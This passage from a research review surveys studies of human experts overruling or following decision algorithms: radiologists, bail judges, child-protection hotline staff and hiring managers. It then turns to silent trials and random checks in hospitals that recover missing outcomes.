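| 20% | Better | +0.073 | +0.143 | She recognises it |
| 20% | Worse | −0.175 | −0.073 | She rejects it |
| 70% | Better | −0.035 | +0.211 | She may reject it or accept it |
| 70% | Worse | −0.229 | +0.130 | She may reject it or accept it |

At a base rate of 20%, the expert's habit of assuming that cases she leaves alone need no action stops her hesitating over the better machine, because most of those cases need none. At 70%, the habit makes matters worse, because she leaves alone many cases that do need action. When a better machine flags them, she counts its correct flags as false alarms. An expert who ignored unverified cases would always recognise the better machine at this base rate.

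The prediction that experts hesitate forever at low base rates therefore depends on how they treat unverified cases. An experiment could test this by giving participants a better machine at a base rate of 20% and hiding the outcome whenever they did not act. Participants who ignored the hidden cases would keep switching between following and overruling the machine, while those who assumed they had been right would come to follow it. Until someone runs such an experiment, the lasting hesitation remains a theoretical result.

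### Radiologists with a more accurate machine

The most detailed evidence on how experts combine a machine's prediction with their own judgment comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. For each possible condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray, and in some cases they also saw the machine's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

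Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess all 324 patients and used their average opinion as the correct answer. This avoids verification bias, because every patient has a correct answer on record regardless of what the participants decided. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with five specialists, who could all miss the same thing.

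The machine was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but it did not use the clinical history. The best possible combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own assessments would have raised that figure to 86%.

In practice, seeing the machine's predictions moved the radiologists' assessments 18.3% closer to the machine's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%. The machine's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but harmed those who would have confidently ruled a condition out and usually been right.

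To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the equation

log odds with the machine = w_M × (evidence from the machine) + w_H × (log odds without it).

An ideal expert would give a weight of 1 to both her own reading and the machine's evidence, counting only what the machine adds to her reading. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the machine's evidence a weight of 0.26. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This is a form of the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe in theory.

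Giving the machine too little weight could not by itself explain the harm, because an expert who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right answer. But an expert who ignores the overlap can move in the wrong direction.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist puts its probability at 60% because she sees a shadow on the X-ray. The machine, which has processed the same shadow, gives 30%. That lower figure may be a reason to lower her estimate, even though 30% is three times the base rate and, considered alone, seems to support her suspicion. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found, she would instead raise her estimate to about 67%.

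The researchers sorted the cases by the effect that ignoring the overlap should have, then measured how the machine's predictions changed the error, which is the distance between a radiologist's probability and the right answer. The average error was 0.22.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
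| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Large gains in a quarter of the cases almost exactly cancelled out smaller losses in the rest, so a hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the machine made no difference.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out how a hospital should divide the work. For each X-ray, the hospital could let the machine decide, or have a radiologist decide with or without seeing the machine's prediction. A radiologist's reading cost about $10. From the radiologists' own recommendations, the researchers estimated that a false alarm was typically half as bad as a missed condition, which implies acting when the probability of the condition is above one third.

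For one of the conditions, airspace opacity, the machine should decide almost every case if missing it costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the hospital should give more cases to radiologists, up to 51%. In most of those cases, the radiologist should not see the machine's prediction. The most accurate division of the work reduced the harm from wrong decisions and saved about $4.90 of radiologists' time per case, compared with having unassisted radiologists read every case.

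This result depends on the radiologists' mistakes. If they combined their own opinion with the prediction correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction. Training might correct some of these mistakes, but the experiment did not test that. About 60% of the participants had already worked with such tools, so experience alone had evidently not been enough to correct them.

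### Overruling in the wrong cases

The radiologists had information that the machine lacked. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested what happens when the person overruling has no such extra information. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a mathematics test, using nine facts about each pupil. They chose whether to get predictions from a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. One group had to submit the prediction unchanged, while the other could adjust it. Nobody received feedback on accuracy during the 20 cases.

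The group that could adjust the predictions changed 63% of them and did slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 points compared with 17.4. These participants adjusted 64% of the better predictions but only 60% of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 points off. Their adjustments to the worst predictions were also smaller, averaging 9.6 points compared with 11.3.

The differences are small, but a supervisor who catches serious mistakes should produce a large difference in the other direction. These participants had little chance of catching such mistakes, because they saw the same facts as the model, had no special knowledge of American schools, and never learned which predictions had been wrong. The experiment is therefore a reason to be wary of supervisors who have no information of their own, but it is weaker evidence about dermatologists who can examine the patient.

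People can also misuse good private information. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025), participants predicted demand for 20 products with a machine's help. They tended to average their own prediction with the machine's, using much the same weights whether or not they had information that the machine lacked.

Suppose a machine forecasts sales of 80 crates and the shop manager expects 120. She should stay close to 120 if she knows about a festival that the machine has no record of, but close to 80 if she has only a hunch. Someone who always averages the two forecasts orders 100 in both cases, trusting the machine too much in the first and too little in the second.

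In the experiment, this habit raised prediction errors by 20% to 61%. Showing participants which facts the machine used reduced the error by 25%, though they still could not see how it worked. In a further experiment, encouraging people to depart from the machine only because of private information reduced the error by 34%. This suggests that supervising experts may benefit more from a list of what the machine takes into account than from a general warning that it can be wrong.

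### The average result and stronger machines

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses appeared in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content. Combinations outperformed both people alone and the machine alone when people were the more accurate of the two, but did worse than the machine alone when the machine was more accurate.

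The last finding is expected, because a person who can't tell which of a better machine's recommendations are wrong will mostly overrule correct ones. The average may also be low partly because of how researchers design these experiments. Without feedback to judge the machine's accuracy and their own, people have little chance of learning when to overrule.

The running meta-analysis that Vaccaro and Almaatouq published in 2026 shows the same average pattern, but individual experiments can turn out differently, especially when people and machines know different things. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players, who formed nine teams and competed alongside 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two machines, each with a stated confidence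 and an explanation. The players then made the final decision.

| Who answers | Share correct |
|---|---|
| The players, before seeing the machines' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two machines, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| The right machine, whenever at least one is right | 77.6% |
| The players, after seeing the machines' answers | 81.7% |

The players' final answers were better than a perfect choice between the two machines' answers would have been. But only 7.7% of them differed from both machines' answers, so the players mostly chose between the machines or accepted what both proposed. They gave up a correct answer for a machine's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where this could happen, and missed a correct suggestion in 3.9%.

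Players were always right when they changed their answer because the two machines agreed, but only 52.3% of the time when they relied on the machines' stated confidence. They were also too easily reassured when one machine repeated their wrong answer, and failed to adopt the other machine's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

When the machines disagreed, the share of cases in which the players picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% during the tournament. The players had been watching which machines answered correctly, and they also began to choose better machines as teammates.

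In another part of the game, any player or machine could answer first, and the team lost points for a wrong answer. Teams could "mute" a machine to stop it from answering for the rest of that game. Eight of the nine teams gained from muting, and together the teams achieved 79% of the improvement that perfect foresight would have allowed. Only 9% of the decisions to mute came at the best moment, and 73% came too late. Muting was only a partial abandonment, because players still saw the machine's suggestions in the part of the game where they had the final say. They could therefore keep learning about a machine they no longer trusted to act alone. An organisation can do the same by recording the recommendations of a machine it has abandoned.

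The question writers deliberately looked for subjects on which either people or machines were weak, which made it easier for the two to complement each other. Newer machines are much stronger than the ones in this tournament, so the players' knowledge might now add less. The experiment shows that skilled people can improve on good machines when the two have different strengths and the players see how the machines perform, but it doesn't show how common these conditions are.

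### When people's decisions train the next machine

A company may train each new version of its machine on the decisions people made with the previous one. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) analyses where this process leads. A new version that copies people's decisions will be better than the old one if people improved on the old one's proposals, and worse if people's changes were harmful. The process stops at a "stable point", where people no longer change the quality of the machine's proposals.

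A company without the true answers can tell that it has reached a stable point but not how good that point is. For example, a hospital that trains its machine on doctors' diagnoses may end up with doctors and a machine that perform equally well and make the same mistakes.

To see what people would do at each stage, the researchers recruited 1,408 participants and analysed the results of 1,289. Each participant solved ten puzzles, choosing from 18 items to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. The score was the value packed as a percentage of the best possible value. Some participants worked alone, and others got suggestions from one of six machines, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

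With the weakest machine's suggestions, participants scored 89.4%, far above the machine's own score but no better than the 90.9% a comparable group scored without help. With the strongest machine, they scored 92.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the machine alone. People added less as the machine improved. Sühr and colleagues concluded that a company starting anywhere in this range would reach a stable point at about 92%.

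Participants sometimes submitted the less valuable packing, even though the screen showed the value of both their own and the machine's. If they had always submitted the better one, the stable point would have been higher. Paying for better results did not seem to help. Among people working without a machine, those who received no bonus and those who received up to 20 pence for each extra percentage point all scored between 88.6% and 90%.

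The 92% figure is a projection. The researchers trained their six machines on the best solutions instead of on participants' decisions, and assumed that each new version would exactly match the previous joint performance. A machine trained on people's decisions might copy them imperfectly, so the process could take longer or end at a different level of performance.

Retraining also makes the machine's agreement with the expert a less useful measure of its accuracy, because a machine trained on her decisions will agree with her more often even if it copies her mistakes.

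### Overruling because others are watching

People may overrule a machine even when they expect it to be right, because following it looks bad. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorise images. Workers gave an initial answer, saw the machine's recommendation and could then change their answer. A personnel specialist would evaluate their results, and the best workers could return for the same task at double the pay.

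In the control group, the evaluator saw only how many final answers were correct. In another group, the evaluator also saw how often each worker had switched to the machine's answer. All the workers knew what the evaluator would see and that the evaluator had been told to judge them by their expected accuracy.

Workers switched to the machine's answer on 30.5% of images when switching was private, but on only 26.2% when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They were no better at choosing when to follow the machine when switching was visible. They spent slightly longer on their initial answers, but these were no more accurate.

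Workers seemed to fear that relying on the machine would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment. More than twice as many asked for their public feedback to emphasise this confidence when the feedback would also mention how much they had used the machine. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew of their strong records did not remove the effect.

Their fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, with their pay depending only on their eventual partner's accuracy. The workers lowered a colleague's rating slightly more for following three additional recommendations than for giving one wrong answer.

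In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the pressure is the opposite, because a mistake looks worse if the expert overruled the machine. Both pressures could exist in one hospital. An audit of missed cancers would discourage dermatologists from overruling the machine's alarms, while a published table of how often each of them agrees with it might encourage them to overrule it more. The rules in the previous section treat overruling as a sign of what an expert believes about the machine, so they become less reliable if she knows that someone is counting how often she overrules it.

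### What a short experiment leaves out

Li and Steyvers's participants learned the truth after each of their 50 cases, so they did not face the problem of missing evidence with which the theory begins. Their success shows that people can adjust their trust when they see the evidence, but not that they would notice which evidence is missing. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when people learn the truth late or not at all.

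Some experiments delay the feedback. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) gave participants recommendations from AI advisers throughout a game and examined how they changed strategy after games that ended well or badly. But the whole session lasted only 60 to 75 minutes. A dermatologist may wait days for a biopsy result and years for a missed cancer to appear, and by then the hospital may have updated the machine.

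Short experiments also can't distinguish lasting hesitation from slow learning. In the earlier example, telling them apart could take many hundreds of cases. Biswas and colleagues gave their participants ten cases per task, and Sele and Chugunova gave theirs 20.

A wrong decision also does little harm in most of these tasks. A participant can find out whether a machine is right by following it once and risking a few pence. Even the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were reading the X-rays of past patients, so none of their decisions led to a needless procedure or left anyone untreated.

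## Records of deployed systems: what happens when experts overrule

Courts, child-protection agencies and employers hold records of decisions about real people in which an expert overruled a machine. These records cover far more cases than most experiments, but the outcome is often missing for some of the people. In the bail records, which researchers have analysed most closely, most experts made the results worse by overruling the machine, while a minority made them better.

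### Judges and a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where bail judges decide whom to release before trial. The law there gives judges the single aim of releasing most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again.

The machine adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges, and gives each defendant two risk scores from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for anyone with the top score for new crime, about 16% of defendants. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases with its help and released 83% of the defendants. They jailed 12% of the defendants the machine would have released, and released 54% of those it would have jailed.

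A judge may overrule the machine because she disagrees about who is risky, or only because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the machine at her release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of her defendants, they ask what would have happened if the court had released the 80% whom the machine ranks as safest.

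### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

The judge jailed some of the people the machine would have released, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers use the court's rota to fill this gap. Defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less at random, so every judge sees a similar mix of people. The researchers can therefore use the results of lenient judges to infer what a strict judge's jailed defendants would have done if released.

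For example, suppose Judge A receives 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 120, or 15%, commit misconduct. The machine would have released the 800 with the lowest risk scores. Judge A released only 680 of those, of whom 85 committed misconduct. Judges B and C, who received similar defendants, released more of the 800 with the lowest scores in their own caseloads.

| | Share of the low-scoring 800 released | Misconduct among those released |
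|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 85% | 12.5% |
| Judge B | 90% | 13.0% |
| Judge C | 95% | 13.5% |
| Line extended to full release | 100% | 14.0% |

If the court had released all 800, we would expect 14% of them, or 112, to commit misconduct. Judge A's choices led to 120 cases, so her overruling raised the misconduct rate by one percentage point. She jailed 120 people whom the machine would have released, about 27 of whom would have committed misconduct. She released 120 others, 35 of whom did. She was right that the people she jailed were riskier than the rest of the low-scoring group, but the people she released in their place were even riskier.

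Angelova and colleagues draw such a line for a series of score limits and join the results to get the misconduct rate under the machine's recommendations at every release rate found among the judges. They then correct for chance, because some judges decided few cases. The estimated misconduct rate is 13.8% if the court releases everyone the machine recommends releasing, and 14.7% if it releases everyone.

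Defendants released by the judges have a misconduct rate that is on average 2.4 percentage points higher than that of the defendants the machine would release at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges do worse than the machine and 10% do better (the standard error on these shares is six percentage points).

The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges do worse than they would by releasing people at random. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with the 14.7% expected if everyone had been released. These figures imply that about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, a lower rate than among those the judges did release. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, which alone could move the 9% by six points in either direction, so the comparison with random release is much less certain than the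 comparison with the machine. Releasing everyone would lower the rate per released person but raise the number of incidents from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants.

Most of this precision comes from the random assignment of judges. Without it, the researchers could only assume that all or none of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, and the share of judges who do worse than the machine could be anything from 0% to 98%. The straight line matters less, because at least 87% of judges still do worse when the researchers extend it only as far as the most lenient judge and allow for the best and worst cases beyond that point.

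*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the same problem more generally. When decision-makers see facts missing from the data, the paper derives only a range of possible results, and only for particular measures of error. To get a single figure, it assumes that every kind of defendant has a real chance of release, and that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. The second assumption fails if judges make good use of facts missing from the records, and researchers studying overruling usually want to know whether they do.

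Angelova and colleagues also tested whether judges look bad because they care about something other than the average misconduct rate. They weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the machine. When they repeated the analysis separately by defendants' race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group.

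### What separates the better judges

The differences among judges are not just luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict how much worse than the machine she would do in the later half. Each additional point of predicted shortfall went with an actual shortfall of 0.69 points on average.

The better judges overrule the machine about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. The two groups differ in how they use information left out of the machine's scores, such as notes about mental illness or threats to a victim.

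To show this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts that the machine uses. If the judges had always decided as predicted, both groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the machine. The better judges' real decisions were more accurate than their predicted ones, and the weaker judges' were less accurate. The weaker group's misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the machine's, and the better group's was 1.5 points below it. The better group is loosely defined, because it includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the machine is under 90%.

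The weaker judges were less willing to release defendants who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors on file, which do predict it. They also set money bail more often, by about 10 percentage points, whereas the better judges more often used conditions such as drug treatment and supervision. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones said they gave more weight to race, and the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

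Weaker judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

Experience, gender, political affiliation and legal training did not reliably predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with only 62 judges and several characteristics tested, one such link could appear by chance.

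### Hotline staff and a faulty score

The bail machine worked as intended. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault made another machine show wrong scores, which let researchers test whether experts notice when a machine breaks.

Since August 2016, staff on the county's child-protection hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children in most calls. They decide whether the county should investigate. The machine makes two predictions, and a flag appears if the score for a child's removal from home reaches 18. A worker who does not want to investigate a flagged call needs a supervisor's approval. For a time, the software read some of the family's records as zeros and miscalculated the scores, but staff could still look up the correct records.

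*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the machine should have shown. Staff overruled 34% of all flags, but 43% of those that should not have appeared. They were even better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families whose scores should have been higher received services as a result, compared with 15% of the other investigated families, so staff were recognizing real risk.

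The follow-up, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), used a regression that held constant the correct score, the month, the worker and the type of allegation. It confirmed that staff made up for scores that were too low. Of the 2,849 calls that should have been flagged, 1,958 were not, but staff investigated those about as often as the calls that were flagged.

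The papers differ on how staff responded to mistaken flags. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff overruled these more often than flags in general, and concluded that staff could spot the errors. Fogliato and colleagues compared wrongly flagged calls with unflagged calls that had similar correct scores. Staff investigated the wrongly flagged calls more often, but those investigations led to action less often, which suggests that the flags prompted some needless investigations. Both findings can be true if a mistaken flag influences staff, but less than a correct one does.

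Neither finding is strong. The follow-up includes only 41 wrongly flagged calls, and in a group that small, chance typically moves a percentage by about eight points. The difference between 34% and 43% is only nine points, and the effect in the follow-up did not meet the researchers' own standard for statistical significance.

The fault also affected some kinds of call more than others. Calls with scores that were too low may have sounded more alarming for reasons unrelated to the missing data, and staff may have responded to that without noticing anything odd about the score. Even so, they must have used information beyond the score. The hotline studies show that experts can protect people from a broken machine, but not that they would improve on a working one, because nobody knows what happened to all the families the county did not investigate.

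Staff also affected who was investigated. If the machine alone had chosen the same number of calls, the county would have investigated 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of other calls. With staff deciding, the figures were 62% and 53%. An organisation that wants a smaller gap could value that result even if accuracy stayed the same.

Experienced staff may be especially important when a machine fails. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that many of these workers had learned to judge calls without a score, and leaves open whether newer staff would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced hotline workers follow the scores more closely than senior colleagues who made these decisions before the machine arrived, so a similar fault might do more damage as the senior staff leave.

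### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, such as data entry or answering calls. The test rates applicants green, yellow or red, and managers may hire whomever they like. The paper mainly measures success by how long new workers stay, because half of those who had left did so within 99 days, much of it spent in paid training. An earlier abstract of the paper reports that introducing the test lengthened stays by about 15%.

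The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Managers who made many exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even when compared with managers who had similar applicants to choose from. If they had made exceptions only when they noticed something promising that the test had missed, their workers should have stayed longer. In the firms that recorded output per hour, there was also no sign that these managers had found more productive workers.

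This method avoids estimating how long each rejected applicant would have stayed. Its weakness, which Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge, is that they could see who was hired but not who received an offer. If a workplace is unpleasant, green applicants may decline its offers and new workers may leave quickly. Its manager would then seem to make many bad exceptions without overruling the test.

The bail study also gives a reason to be cautious about judging experts by how often they overrule the machine. Hiring managers who made more exceptions did worse, but the bail study found no clear link between how often judges overruled the machine and how well they did. Using the hiring result to justify restricting the judges who overrule most would therefore restrict some of the best judges.

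### Whether fuller feedback helps

Stock ordering is a useful comparison because its outcomes are mostly visible. If hidden outcomes were the main reason experts overrule badly, shop managers should overrule much better than judges do.

Overruling an automated system can lower overall performance, according to research on pricing and stock ordering summarised by Fogliato and colleagues. But one of the studies they cite, by Van Donselaar and colleagues in 2010, found that store managers can also add value. The managers considered the cost of handling goods in the shop and the extra sales that better-stocked shelves might bring, which the ordering system did not. A manager who orders early to spread out the work may look wrong to someone who checks only the sales forecast, so even a complete sales record may not show the value of her decision.

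These settings differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of feedback. Experts also may not have seen the outcomes recorded in a database. When a released defendant is arrested again, the new case generally goes to a different judge, and the recruiters in the hiring study probably did not manage the people they hired. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular reports on the defendants they released who later committed misconduct, but their study did not test this. Experiments such as Li and Steyvers's, in which people saw the right answer after every case, provide better evidence that feedback helps.

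### Replacing only the experts who do worse

If some experts do better than the machine and others do worse, an organisation could adopt it only for the cases of those who do worse. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, developed a method for choosing which experts to replace and tried it on records of health checks for couples in China who were planning a pregnancy. The records include each doctor's assessment of whether the pregnancy was at risk and how the pregnancy turned out.

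The researchers trained a machine on past cases. Given one pregnancy that ended in an abnormal birth and one that did not, it ranks the first as riskier only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The machine catches more abnormal births when its threshold for flagging a case is lowered, but it also raises more false alarms. Plotting its sensitivity against its false alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve, and each doctor's sensitivity and false alarm rate give a single point. If the point lies below the curve, the machine has one setting that catches more abnormal births without more false alarms, and another that raises fewer false alarms without missing more abnormal births. Comparing doctors with the whole curve is fairer than comparing them with the machine at one fixed threshold, because some doctors are more cautious than others.

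But a doctor's point is only an estimate. Suppose 20 of her 400 patients had an abnormal birth and she flagged eight of them. Her measured sensitivity is 40%, though with so few cases chance could easily shift it by 11 percentage points. Feng and colleagues therefore replace a doctor only if the evidence that the machine is better reaches the 95% probability level.

By that standard, the machine outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. The researchers then used a separate part of the data to test letting the machine decide for those doctors while the others made their own decisions. Compared with the doctors alone, sensitivity rose by 46.6% and the false alarm rate fell by 10.1%. The method replaced 51.2% of doctors who had worked only in township clinics and 39.8% of those who had worked only in county hospitals. The researchers also tried choosing between doctor and machine for each patient separately,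 but this did no better.

These doctors never saw the machine's predictions, so the study compares experts alone with the machine alone and doesn't show how well they would have supervised it. The method also assumes that each doctor applies the same threshold to all her patients. A doctor who had good reason to be more cautious with some of them could look less skilled than she is. And if a doctor's warning led a couple to take precautions that prevented an abnormal birth, her correct warning would be recorded as a false alarm.

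The Chinese doctors typically did not learn how the pregnancies turned out, so they had little chance of finding out for themselves whether they needed help. An organisation that links each assessment to its outcome can check this for them.

It needs enough cases per expert, though. The bail judges decided about 600 cases each on average, and for a judge with that many, chance moves the misconduct rate by roughly 1.6 points. Since the average gap between judges and machine was 2.4 points, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges did worse than the machine, but generally could not say with confidence which ones, so a court may know that many of its judges should overrule less without being able to identify them.

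### Reasons, beliefs and lasting hesitation

A record with enough outcomes can show how much overruling helps or hurts on average, and how much that varies among experts. It seldom shows why an expert overruled the machine, or whether she thought the machine was better than she was.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports research by Stevenson and Doleac on an algorithm used in sentencing. Judges departed from its advice based partly on the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race. A judge who is lenient with a young offender may believe that the algorithm overestimated the risk, or may accept its estimate but think that young people deserve another chance.

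Following the machine can be just as hard to interpret. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail cases in which judges received a recommendation only some of the time. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. The results fit the idea that a recommendation protects the judge from blame if the defendant later offends. A judge might therefore follow a machine she doesn't trust, much like the fearful expert in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

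Experts' discussions reveal more about their reasons than their decisions do. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the workers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. A record of decisions alone would not show whether a worker had ignored a middling score or had considered it and disagreed.

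These gaps make it hard to test the central prediction of *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, that an expert may hesitate forever over whether to adopt a better machine when the base rate is low. The hotline is the closest match, because an investigation reveals the outcome and most investigations do not lead to services. Staff there have kept overruling the machine for years. By 2024 the county had set its software to propose an investigation by default for the highest-risk calls and none for many low-risk ones. Its human services department reports in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that supervisors regularly overruled these defaults. That could be lasting hesitation, but staff also get information by telephone that the machine does not have, so combining their own judgment with the machine's prediction may be the best policy however good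 they believe the machine to be.

The bail judges also kept overruling the machine, although the court had used some version of it since the mid-2000s. The theory does not predict this. Releasing a defendant reveals the outcome, so release corresponds to acting in the model, and it is the right choice for about 85% of defendants. In the earlier example, an expert who saw outcomes at such a high base rate would come to recognise a better machine. The judges may have failed to do so because they rarely learned what happened to the people they released, or because updates changed the machine.

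To look for hesitation, researchers would need to track when each expert overrules the machine and what outcomes she sees. Even then, swings in overruling would not be enough to show hesitation, because they can have causes unrelated to the machine. After hearing about an unrelated violent crime, judges jailed more of the defendants whom the machine recommended releasing, then returned to normal within about four shifts. In a table of decisions, this would look like a brief loss of trust in the machine.

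## Workplace trials and checks that recover the missing outcomes

If an organisation can't tell from its records whether its machine is better than its experts, it can collect the missing outcomes. It can use any of five designs, which recover different information.

| Design | What it recovers | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The expert's own decisions and the machine's recommendations, side by side | The true state of cases the expert leaves alone |
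| Random verification | The true state of a sample of those cases | Whether using the machine improves results |
| Blinded second reading | Independent opinions on the same case | Cases that every reader misses |
| Long follow-up | Missed cases that later come to light | Missed cases that never do |
| Random assignment to expert, machine or both | The results of each arrangement | Which single recommendations were right |

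### Silent trials in hospitals

In a silent trial, the expert decides alone while the machine runs in the background, so it does not influence her decisions. Every case she verifies also tests the machine.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a trial kept a faulty machine away from patients. The Toronto team had trained the machine to identify from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. On past images, it ranked an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one 90% of the time. When it ran silently on 523 kidneys in late 2020, that figure fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and it flagged every kidney at the threshold the team had chosen.

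The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the image files were in a different format. Giving the machine each child's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped, but saving the new images in the old format raised the figure to about 85%. After retraining, the machine reached 91% in another silent trial, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%.

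This trial did not remove verification bias. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child went on to have surgery, a decision that depended on the surgeons. If the machine had flagged an obstruction that the surgeons overlooked, the flag would have counted as a false alarm.

Some outcomes become known whatever the staff decide, so a silent trial is enough to measure accuracy. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) reports a six-month silent trial of a machine that predicts how long children will stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The hospital knows the length of stay for all 1,052 admissions. Missed appointments are just as easy to check. *From prediction to practice* (2026) describes a machine that ranks patients by their risk of missing an MRI scan. Its rankings were correct 65%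 of the time on past data and 61% of the time during a 13-month silent trial, partly because the mix of appointments had changed. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026), a three-month silent run on 884 clinical notes also gave somewhat worse results than tests on old notes.

Few hospitals publish their silent trials, and nobody seems to have counted how many run them. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of medical AI after its development and included only 18, four of which describe a silent trial or another kind of staged introduction. They also cite a 2026 review which found that researchers use the term "silent trial" inconsistently and have no formal guidance to follow.

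The right length for a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the machine predicts, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025). At a base rate of 6%, a hospital needs about 1,700 patients to see 100 cases that need action. If the machine predicts death within six months, the hospital must also wait six months after the last patient enters the trial.

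A silent trial can't show what happens once people see the machine's output, however long it lasts. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) therefore treat it as a test of local accuracy and recommend other designs to find out whether patients do better.

### How many random checks a comparison needs

A hospital could find out what was wrong with a random sample of the patients the expert sent home. Because the sample is random, the hospital can use the results to estimate how common each condition was among everyone she sent home.

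The dermatologist in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and the machine has 95% and 70%. The hospital doesn't know that she misses 10% of cancers and the machine misses 5%. It runs the machine without showing her its predictions, while she orders biopsies for everyone she flags.

Cancers that both catch or both miss can't affect which of them misses more. The comparison depends only on a, the share of all patients who have a cancer that only the machine flags, and c, the share who have a cancer that only she flags. With a base rate of 6% and independent mistakes,

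a = 0.06 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.0057 and c = 0.06 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0027.

For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about

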